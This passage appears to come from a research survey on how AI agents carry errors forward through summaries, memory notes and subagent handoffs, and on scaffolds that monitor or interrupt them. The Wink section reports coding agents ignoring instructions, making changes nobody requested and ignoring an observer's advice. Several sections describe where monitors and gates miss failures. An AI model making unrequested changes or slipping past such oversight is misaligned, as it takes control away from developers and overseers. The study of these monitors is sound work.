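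Two models could exchange failures. Let *S*(A, B) be the success rate of model A when it continues model B's failed runs. The average effect of continuing one's own work is then

½ [*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B) − *S*(B, A)].

The following numbers are invented.

| | A's failed runs | B's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 20% | 30% |
| B continues | 25% | 35% |

Models A and B both do 10 points worse on A's failures than on B's. A's failures are therefore harder to repair, and A's lower score on them does not show that it trusts its own work too much. The formula gives ½ (20 + 35 − 30 − 25) = 0.

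A negative result would still be ambiguous. A model might do badly with its own failures because it still has the same blind spots, like the agents that rebuilt a dead end from an empty context. The researchers would therefore also need to give one model the same failed history, including both reasoning and actions, under different descriptions.

An experiment would have to vary who the prompt says did the work (the model or a colleague) separately from where the work appears (in the model's own earlier turns or in a document in the user's message). Moving the work from earlier turns to a document changes its format as well as its apparent source. Some of the inherited work should also be correct, because otherwise an agent that distrusts everything would get the best score.

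*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing a failure to an agent's history requires rerunning the agent with a different history. The paper proposes an experiment that does this in paired comparisons, with 288 states in the main test, but the experiment had not yet been run.

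## Evidence on summaries, notes and memories that agents write for themselves

The agents in the restart experiments inherited whole files and histories. In an ordinary long run, an agent more often inherits a few lines of its own text. A claim in those lines, such as a coding agent's guess about why a test is failing, can sound more certain each time a model rewrites it.

| Where the text is | What it contains | What has gone |
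|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning, step 12 | The test probably fails because of caching; I have not looked at the cache settings | |
| First summary | Test probably fails because of caching | The admission that the agent had not checked |
| Second summary | Cause of test failure: caching. To do: disable the cache | The word "probably" |
| Notes file | Tests in this project fail because of caching; clear the cache first | The link to one test on one occasion |

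By the last row, the guess has lost the word that marked it as uncertain and any mention that it came from a thought the agent never tested, and it has gained an instruction. The agent gathered no new evidence between rows, and each change is the kind of shortening that any summary needs. An agent that opens the notes file in a later session finds the guess stated as a general fact about the project and has no reason to suspect that it was a guess.

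### How a hedge gets lost

Some commercial memory products use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, with five tentative phrasings of a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to admin. Both products stored all five as a flat statement that Alice was an admin, while a control store that kept each message word for word preserved the tentative wording. Kwon also ran mem0 with four different models doing the rewriting, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings.

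Kwon then gave an agent that decides access requests the false claim that Alice was an admin, when her true role was viewer. When the agent's memory stated the claim flatly, each of the five models tested granted 81% of the requests, which seems to be every request that an admin's role would cover. Attributing the claim to a user made a real difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted 47%. Adding a forged "system of record" label left the rate at 81%.

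The wording mattered much more. With "probably" in the sentence, the two Claude models granted nothing and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" had little effect, since four of the five models treated it exactly like a flat statement. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, discounted nearly all hearsay of this kind.

These results are evidence against the idea that models weigh a statement mainly by who made it, although Kwon did not compare an agent's own statements with other people's. They also mean that omitting a statement's hedge does more damage than omitting its source.

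Kwon tested how far a false value spreads by having agents take several further steps that depended on it. In a running-total task, all five later totals were wrong, which was unavoidable because the agent had nothing else to calculate from. In the other tasks, the agent could have referred the decision to someone else, but it still wrongly approved spending in about 66% of cases and wrongly granted access in 77%.

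Attaching a label that the value was never verified gave uneven protection. In the access task, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. An instruction to distrust the value stopped nearly all wrong decisions, but it also made agents refer every request onward when the stored value was correct. Two other measures worked better:

- Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory as a second source, and they made every decision correctly.
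- Kwon told the model that writes the memories to keep the speaker's doubts. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that the speaker had made with confidence.

The tasks were artificial, and the remarks came from users, whereas the caching claim comes from the agent. The products also handled corrections well when they processed them. If a conversation mentioned that Alice had lost the role, both updated the record and the agent granted nothing. The failures occurred when Alice lost the role in a session that the product never processed.

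### Entries that the summariser adds

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that popular agent systems use for compacting an agent's history, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. With those prompts, the model writing the summary has to work out what the agent should do next, and it writes the answer alongside the facts.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in the OpenClaw scaffold while working on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. They counted an entry as supported if a tool's output or the previous summary established it. Support was missing for 3.4% of the entries that list exact identifiers, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-do items and 86.1% of pending user requests. These shares are upper limits, because the model that labeled the entries tended to miss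 support.

They then traced failed runs from the failed check back to the action that caused the failure. Of 44 failures, nine came from a scenario with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the remaining 35, the agent had followed a specific entry in the summary. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted a tool output, and four were supported.

In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do item to send the friend the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Fifteen of the 29 cases involved a restated requirement like this one.

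The figure of 29 does not by itself show that the entries caused the failures, since agents that succeed also act on their summaries. The 35 runs come from only ten scenarios, and language models did the tracing, although two separate rounds agreed on every run. Unsupported entries were usually correct too, at 90.6% compared with 92.2% for supported ones.

Unlike the guess in the caching example, most unsupported decisions and to-do items in the summaries did not last. Only 20.5% reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four unsupported items because the model kept writing new ones. Guesses that survive several compactions may therefore be less common than new guesses added at each one. But a guess that appears in only one summary can still mislead the agent if it acts on that summary before the next one is written.

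### Checking each entry against its source

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent sees them:

1. The usual model writes the usual summary.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and collects the passages of tool output most relevant to them.
3. A separate judge model, Jev, estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool's output or from the previous summary.
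4. The program deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest word for word. The agent continues from what remains, and the process repeats at the next compaction.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs. OfficeBench consists of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and agent | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Filtered by Jev | Filtered by the agent's own model |
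|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 60.0 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 70.5 |

Filtering with Jev helped in every setting and recovered more than half of what GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to compaction. Average success improved less, by at most 5.3 percentage points, and MiniMax-M3's average on OfficeBench fell by one point. The judge cost less than $2 per thousand tasks.

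When the model that wrote the summary also filtered it, the results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings. The model deleted about as many entries as Jev did, so leniency towards its own text is not the obvious reason. It was less consistent, though. Its answers changed on 8.6% of entries when it was asked the same questions five times, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

The filter sometimes deletes useful entries, such as a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the original request, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of its three runs. In these tasks the request always stayed in the context, so the agent could go back to it. Deleting notes that restate the request would be riskier in a long conversation where earlier requests also drop out of the context.

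### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A summary is written before anyone can know what the agent will need from it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent continue with its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps without having read it. A judge then checks whether the summary supports the same plan as those steps and contains the facts the agent used in them. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and evidence from the full history.

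The method improved results in all twelve settings, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, rising from 22.0% to 30.8% in one SWE-bench Verified setting and from 20.4% to 29.2% in another. When the researchers removed the judge but still let the agent continue during compaction, accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the improvement came from the judge's check.

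The judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries. Compaction began at around a fifth of the average run's length, so each run had several chances to go wrong, which may explain how so few rejections led to gains of this size.

In one case of a distorted summary, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. It had finished the first file when the summary replaced its plan with an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed this instruction and broke the code. Such additions were rare. About 90% of the compaction failures in Slipstream's workloads were omissions. For example, one summary dropped the candidate that later turned out to be the right answer.

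Min and Chen's failures mostly involved something the summary had added. Their search method may explain part of the difference. They started from a wrong action, which an entry in the summary had usually prompted, whereas an omission leaves no entry to trace the action back to.

### A distorted summary and a faithful copy of a mistake

A summary can mislead an agent even when it accurately records what the agent believed. If the agent already believed that caching was the cause, a summary that lists caching as the cause will repeat the agent's mistake about the test. In the sales report task, the agent had dropped its hedge by step 4, before any compaction. The summary at step 8 repeated the agent's wrong diagnosis, and its only distortion was to add "confirmed".

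Slipstream is poorly suited to catching a mistaken belief that the summary copies faithfully, because it tests the summary against the agent's own next steps. An agent that accepts the caching explanation will adjust the cache, and the judge will find the summary consistent with that step. If the summary had omitted the explanation, the judge might report the omission and put the explanation back.

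Source-judged compaction would delete the claim if no tool output mentioned caching. It would probably keep an entry that cited a real line about the cache but drew the wrong conclusion from it, like the four supported entries among Min and Chen's 29. It also accepts the previous summary as a source, so it is unlikely to remove a false claim that has already got through.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by compaction alone in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compact the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser.

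Bad summaries account for only part of this loss. The agent had no more steps than the successful run had needed, so it would sometimes have failed even with its full history. Inherited mistakes can explain little of the loss, because these histories had led to success.

When a summary omitted information, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early, so overstating certainty can end a search too soon as well as prolong a bad one.

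The harm from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web search, success fell from 52.9% with early compaction to 34.6% with late compaction, because everything the agent had learned was in its context. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the changed files preserved much of the work. When compaction came at the earliest point in coding, agents did about as well without a summary (66.7%) as with one (64.0%).

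### What notes add and what they cost

Unlike a summary, which lasts for one run, a note can help or harm many. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, had DeepSeek V4 Flash write short lessons from earlier runs and use them on new tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. It averaged 79.5 out of 100 across eight sets of tasks without memory and 87.0 with the lessons. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, improved more, from 71.2 to 90.9 on three of the sets.

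Agents did worse on some tasks with memory than without it. Lee, Choi and colleagues collected 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In most of the others, the agent applied a valid item where it did not belong, misused it or overlooked a better one.

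In one example, a model wrote a rule that a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp, even though the run it drew the rule from contradicted this. The model's only feedback was whether the run had succeeded, so it had to guess which actions had mattered.

A wrong lesson can also shape the runs from which a model draws new lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Suppose an agent follows the caching note and clears the cache, then corrects a wrong date in the test, which was the real fault, and the test passes. A model that reads the record of this run may again conclude that clearing the cache fixes failing tests, even if somebody has deleted the original note.

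To limit this, they built a memory that keeps the records of past runs, writes any advice afresh for each task and then discards it. They compared it with other kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, using three open models on three sets of tasks. The table shows average success on tasks outside the training set.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
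| Records of runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% |
| Records of runs, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory worked better than none, but adding stored lessons to the records helped little and often lowered success. A closer comparison gave agents the same temporary advice and varied only whether they kept it afterwards. Agents that discarded it did better in all four settings tested, by margins from 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 28.0 points for Llama 4 Scout, both on household tasks.

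It is uncertain whether error reproduction explains these margins. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, lessons from runs that had used flagged lessons were flagged more often than other lessons. But task difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a lesson that agents retrieve mainly for hard tasks looks harmful whatever it contains.

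In a more direct test, the researchers planted correct or incorrect skills for 30 AppWorld tasks. Success was 23% with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, correct skills led to about five more successful tasks and incorrect skills to about one fewer.

Screening lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 chose which lessons to keep, the success rate with the lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on an online shopping test. Adding the approved lessons to the memory that held temporary advice lowered the success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

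### Lessons drawn from bad luck

A sound decision sometimes fails by chance, and a lesson written afterwards may advise against repeating it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented situations, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 runs per tool. One tool had worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In the scripted previous run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed because of a temporary fault. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

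Nakayashiki fixed the analysis before collecting answers from 11 recent models. The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson, and in 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. Both conditions included the same log and the same information about the failure, so the lesson changed the models' decisions without giving them any new information.

Models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 began its assessment with "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". For five of the eleven models, the data ruled out an effect as large as ten points.

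If the log did not include a statement that failures were independent of one another, a recent failure could mean that the tool was currently broken, so switching was not always a mistake. Most of the effect came from these cases, where it was 18.1 points, compared with 4.2 points when the log included that statement.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. These lessons therefore made agents abandon a good approach rather than persist with a bad one. The CRUX research agents made a similar mistake when they treated one small failed test as a refutation, and storing that conclusion as a lesson would carry the mistake into later projects.

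Two changes to the instructions for writing lessons helped. Telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known at the time reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction, which also let the model conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

### A stale note from a parent agent

An agent that starts a subagent may pass on its whole context, including conclusions that it has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied this on adding and counting tasks, using small Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. The subagent always had enough evidence to find the answer itself. Sometimes it also received the parent's correct conclusion, an outdated one, or both, with up to 32 copies of the outdated one.

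| Model | Correct with evidence only | Change with a correct note | Change with a correct note and 32 stale copies | Followed the stale note when it came alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | +29 | 0 | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | +31 | −19 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | +18 | +15 | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | +15 | +13 | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | +20 | +20 | not tested |

Only the 1.7B model did clearly worse than it would have with no inherited notes. The smallest model also followed stale notes, but it had gained so much from the correct note that the two effects cancelled out. The models from 4B upward seemed almost unaffected by stale notes.

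But when the stale note arrived without a correct one (last column), the 4B and 8B models followed it at least 90% of the time, although the evidence contradicted it. When given both notes, they had apparently compared them and chosen the newer one without going back to the evidence. The caching note in the invented example would also usually arrive without a correct one.

The same pattern appeared when a parent model wrote the notes itself during a task. The 1.7B model did 43 points worse with 32 stale copies, while the 4B and 8B models showed no significant harm. Passing on only the correct conclusion raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 94.8%, but the researchers knew which conclusion was correct, and a parent agent may not. They did not test whether much stronger models, with thinking on, would follow a single stale note.

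### Keeping the evidence within reach

If agents trust notes because they cannot check them, keeping the original record should help. WikiTrace, a system by Lee, Choi and colleagues, stores each lesson with two links, one to an explanation of why the run it came from succeeded or failed, and one to the complete record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and has instructions in its prompt to open the linked record whenever an action fails, or if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or came from a failed run.

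WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links, and cost 1.17 times as much per task. The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory when it used WikiTrace, and 6.5% when it used the unlinked lessons. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7% of them, so the lessons helped even on these tasks.

In the text-based tasks, the agent opened the records in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where it opened them, what it read led it to change its plan. WikiTrace's advantage over plain lessons was largest when the agent opened the records after something had gone wrong.

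Runs in which the agent opened none of the links also did better than runs with lessons alone. Perhaps the instruction to check made the agent more selective, since it reported using fewer lessons. The comparison changed both the links and the instruction, so it cannot separate their effects.

A link to a note's source helps only if the agent follows it, and an agent with many notes cannot follow every link. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six notes and could open the sources of two before making a business decision. According to one note, an earlier discount had driven customers away and the company must not repeat it. A newer record had withdrawn this restriction, and an agent that opened the note's source would see both the older record and the newer one.

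Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened that source in 20.1% of cases, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki replaced the restriction with neutral text. The agents evidently treated a firm prohibition as settled. In 116 of 150 cases where the restriction was out of date, they made the decision that fitted the old note.

Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the two checks to the stale note. Decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, and from 92 to 247 out of 250 in a further ten models. Agents that opened the source unprompted also followed the new record every time. This strongly supports the explanation that agents fail to check what is already there, because they followed the old restriction from not looking at the source rather than from attachment to it.

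Showing the date of the latest record beside each note had no measurable benefit, but a one-sentence rule worked much better. In a version of the test where three of the six notes were restrictions, Nakayashiki told the agents to give priority to notes that limited one of the possible actions, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The rule suited this test because the stale note restricted the very action that the situation made tempting. A stale note of another kind, such as the one about caching, might still go unchecked. The problem also shrank when agents had more checks available. With four checks for six notes, they opened the critical source in 88.7% of cases.

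### Training a model to write better memories

Some agents rewrite their whole memory after every action, using the previous version and the latest observation, so a false claim in one version can pass into the next, as the false goals did in the Pokémon run. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested four additions to the training of a model that writes such memories. One trained it to predict a reward-related label, and another trained it to predict what would come next. A third matched its internal representation to that of a reference memory, and the fourth made that representation less sensitive to changes in the incoming memory.

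The fourth addition most directly targets inherited errors, since a model that reacts less to its old memory should pass on fewer of them. But reward prediction gave the best task results on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and it also beat all four additions combined.

Better task results do not prove that the memories contained fewer false claims, as Choi, Jeong and colleagues note. They traced individual claims in only one run of the baseline agent, where errors persisted despite observations that should have corrected them. A fair test would also count the true facts each method loses, because a model could remove inherited errors by discarding most of what it had written.

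## Trials of scaffolds that make agents reconsider

A scaffold can also determine when an agent should reconsider, as the ImpasseBench monitor, the restart rule and the checks on summaries do. Other scaffolds react to repetition, check the run at intervals, hold back an edit, or prompt the model to reconsider. An intervention's trigger largely determines which failures it can catch.

### Counting identical calls

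The easiest trigger to detect is an agent repeating the same action. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, describe a scaffold that counts consecutive calls to the same tool with the same arguments. After five identical calls, it adds a one-time reminder to change approach. After eight identical calls that all fail, it ends the run.

This rule needs no extra model, but the study doesn't show how much it helps, because Fan and colleagues left the detector on in all 176 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold settings they compared. They were studying planning, tools and context management.

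The rule also misses an agent that varies its fixes for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the agent in the sales report task carries on after step 10:

| Step | Call | Result | Identical calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Run the tests | Total too high | 1 |
| 12 | Rewrite the fourth join | Edit confirmed | 1 |
| 13 | Run the tests | Total too high | 1 |
| 14 | Rewrite the first join another way | Edit confirmed | 1 |
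| 15 | Run the tests | Total too high | 1 |
| 16 | Add a filter to the second join | Edit confirmed | 1 |
| 17 | Run the tests | Total too high | 1 |

The count never rises above 1, although the same test has failed four times. A looser rule could ignore the edits and count the failed tests, but it would also flag an agent that has the right diagnosis and a difficult bug, because that agent also alternates between edits and failed tests until an edit works. To tell the two apart, the scaffold would have to determine whether changing a join could ever lower the total. This limitation matters because, in the annotated coding runs, repairing the wrong problem wasted more steps than repetition did.

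### Sampling a different action

Exact matching works badly for agents that operate a screen, since two clicks on the same button can land a few pixels apart. *CANDID* uses a looser rule and then changes the action itself:

1. A program compares the proposed action with the last five. It flags a third click near the same point, a third identical piece of typing, or a third scroll or wait. It also looks for repeating cycles of two to four actions.
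2. The model looks at the screenshot and recent steps and judges whether the agent is stuck. The prompt leaves out what the program found, to avoid biasing the answer.
3. If the model agrees, the scaffold samples four alternative actions from it. The program deletes any that would continue the loop, and the model chooses from the rest.

When the agent declares the task done, the scaffold also samples four more actions and ends the run only if all four agree.

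The researchers tested three small models on 361 OSWorld tasks, with five runs per setting, and success rates rose by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for OpenCUA-7B, which used only the completion check, so not all of the improvement came from breaking loops. Qwen3-VL-8B, which used only loop recovery, rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps.

Written advice had less effect. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B succeeded on 35.3% of tasks without help, 37.0% when the scaffold added a written warning that it was looping, and 38.8% with both parts of the method. After the warning, it still repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, much like the agents that noticed an inherited error but left it in place.

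In 83.9% of the loops, all four alternative actions were of the same type, such as clicks in different places. Such small changes can get an agent past a button that doesn't respond, but they are less likely to lead it to replace a bad plan. The researchers acknowledge that their detector may miss longer or irregular loops.

The method used 19% more prompt tokens and 10% more time. Making the detector react to the second repetition instead of the third lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate to 33.0%, almost back to its level without the method, probably because some repeated actions are legitimate.

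### An observer that sends advice

A model that reads the whole run could detect more than a counter can. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer of this kind for a coding assistant that thousands of developers use at Meta. At fixed intervals, the scaffold sends the observer the trajectory so far, and the observer checks it for four kinds of misbehaviour while the agent keeps working. If the observer finds a fault, the scaffold adds advice to the agent's context as soon as the advice is ready, without showing it to the developer.

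To find out how common these faults were, Nanda and colleagues ran classifiers over about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of use. They also compared two Claude models.

| Misbehaviour | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
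| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Any of these | 29.2% | not given | not given |

Loops were more common with Opus 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.5, although developers may have given the two models different work. The definition of a loop includes repeated edits to the same file and long reasoning that makes no progress, as well as literal repetition.

Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one intervention and 79.1% of sessions with several. A judge model evaluated the 15 steps after the advice and classified an agent as recovered if the fault did not return and the work clearly moved forward. These figures have no comparison group, and some agents had already recovered before the advice arrived.

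A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the effect. The observer checked 711 sessions without sending advice and 759 in which it could send advice. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks in the first group and 15.1% in the second. This reduction of about a fifth is far smaller than a recovery rate of 90% might suggest.

Nanda and colleagues also turned the observer on for half of the live traffic for 15 days. With the observer, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions with the observer also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These savings are useful across thousands of developers, but none of these figures measures whether the agents' code was correct more often.

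Agents most often failed to recover because they ignored the advice, which was the reason in 37% of the cases the team read. Even an agent that follows the advice may keep its original diagnosis of the problem. In the sales report task, for example, the observer might well flag the repeated edits, but an agent told to try something else could move to another join.

### A supervisor that can order a new plan

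An agent cannot ignore a supervisor whose decisions an ordinary program carries out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-PólyaMath*, built such a system for competition mathematics. It has three roles, all played by GPT-5.5 in the main version:

- The Reasoner explores the problem, writes a plan, usually of six to ten steps, and works through it.
- The Verifier reviews each step. It can accept the step, challenge it, send the work back to an earlier step or propose a new plan.
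- The Meta-Strategist supervises and keeps one continuous context for the whole problem. When anyone proposes a new plan, it decides whether to continue, go back, replan or give up.

Going back resets the Reasoner's context to a fresh session that contains the verified results but not the abandoned argument. When the supervisor approves a new plan, it also lists directions that the plan must avoid. The supervisor is prompted to treat a long disagreement as a sign that the plan is wrong, and to replan when in doubt.

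One problem was to find the largest constant that makes an inequality true. GPT-5.5 alone got it right in one of eight attempts, and in the example Wu and colleagues give, it settled on the wrong answer, 3/4. The system's first plan was also to prove that the answer was 3/4. The Reasoner ran out of time on this plan three times, and each time the program sent the Reasoner back to an earlier step without success. The supervisor had the record of all three failures and concluded that the claim was false, not just hard to prove. It ruled out 3/4, and the next plan led to the correct answer, 1/2.

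On Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard problems that includes this one, the system scored 93.8%, compared with 80.2% for GPT-5.5 alone. Wu and colleagues then removed parts one at a time from a cheaper version that used GPT-5.2 to find out which ones mattered. Each figure below is an average over four attempts, except for some of the scores for GPT-5.2 alone, which come from a public leaderboard.

| Version | Apex 2025 (12 problems) | Putnam 2025 (12 problems) | IMO 2025 (6 problems) |
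|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 13.5% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
| Full system | 52.1% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Supervisor without memory | 41.7% | 83.3% | 25.0% |
| No supervisor | 41.7% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| No going back or replanning | 16.7% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

Removing the ability to go back or replan hurt performance the most, and that version scored far below GPT-5.2 alone on Putnam and IMO problems. A fixed plan with step-by-step review seems to have trapped the model, and some of the benefit of going back came from undoing harm from the rest of the scaffold. The supervisor's memory may also matter, but six IMO problems are too few to measure its effect well.

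The wrong supervisor can also lower the score. When Claude Opus 4.7 supervised and GPT-5.5 kept the other two roles, they scored 58.3% on Apex 2025, well below GPT-5.5 alone. This is some evidence against the idea that models mainly need another model to question their work. But Opus 4.7 was much weaker on these problems, so an equally capable outside model might still help.

The system is expensive. An average Apex problem took 87 minutes and about 24 model calls, and the longest averaged more than eight hours.

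### Holding back an edit until the evidence is in

In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ECLoop, a gate that acts before the agent commits to a change. ECLoop restricts only source code edits and the final submission, so the agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely.

At the start, a language model reads the bug report and lists what the agent should observe before it makes each kind of change. One condition might be that the agent must open every function that calls the function it wants to edit. A program links these conditions to actual files and functions, and drops any that it cannot check. If *C*ₜ is the set of conditions at step *t*, the gap for a proposed action *a* is

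*U*ₜ(*a*) = {conditions in *C*ₜ that apply to *a* and that the trajectory has not met}.

The action goes ahead if *U*ₜ(*a*) is empty. Otherwise the program holds it and reports what is missing to the agent. The program checks each condition against the commands the agent ran and their output, so the agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have checked it. After three holds on the same target, the program lets the action through.

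Xu and colleagues tested the gate on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two models in two scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Solved without gate | Solved with gate | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
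| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The gate saved tokens even after counting the call that writes the conditions, presumably because agents spent less time on edits that led nowhere.

Holding back an edit when evidence was missing worked better than only telling the agent what was missing. In a test on 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when it was told what evidence was missing but could edit anyway. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the structured conditions.

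These results support the explanation that agents fail to check. The models could find and use the evidence, but often did so only when the scaffold made them wait. Asking them to review their own finished patches up to three times slightly lowered the success of both models.

The gate checks only whether an agent has seen something, so an agent can pass it without understanding what it saw. In the sales report task, the agent had run the query and received the two import times before it edited anything, so it would have met a condition to inspect the duplicate rows. The same model also wrote the conditions and did the repair, and might overlook the same things in both roles.

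### Asking the model to think again

The simplest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to reconsider. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) first examined whether models benefit from changing strategy on their own, for instance after writing "Wait, let's re-evaluate". They collected more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they had trained with reinforcement learning.

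Such changes of strategy appeared in 6.3% of cases, and results were usually worse when they did. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed strategy and 32.7% when it did not. Part of this gap arises because hard problems cause more changes of strategy. After allowing for differences between problems, accuracy was still about eight percentage points lower with a change of strategy.

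The researchers then asked the model each question again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers but replaced 23,500 right ones with wrong ones. On crossword clues, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because about two thirds of its original answers were wrong. At the same two rates, a model that was right more than half the time would lose accuracy. Better models may have very different rates, and the trial tested single answers rather than agent runs in which the earlier work has already changed a file.

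### When an interruption does more harm than good

The same trade-off applies to any monitor that interrupts a run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express it with three quantities. *p* is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that become successes with it, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

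*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

so intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*).

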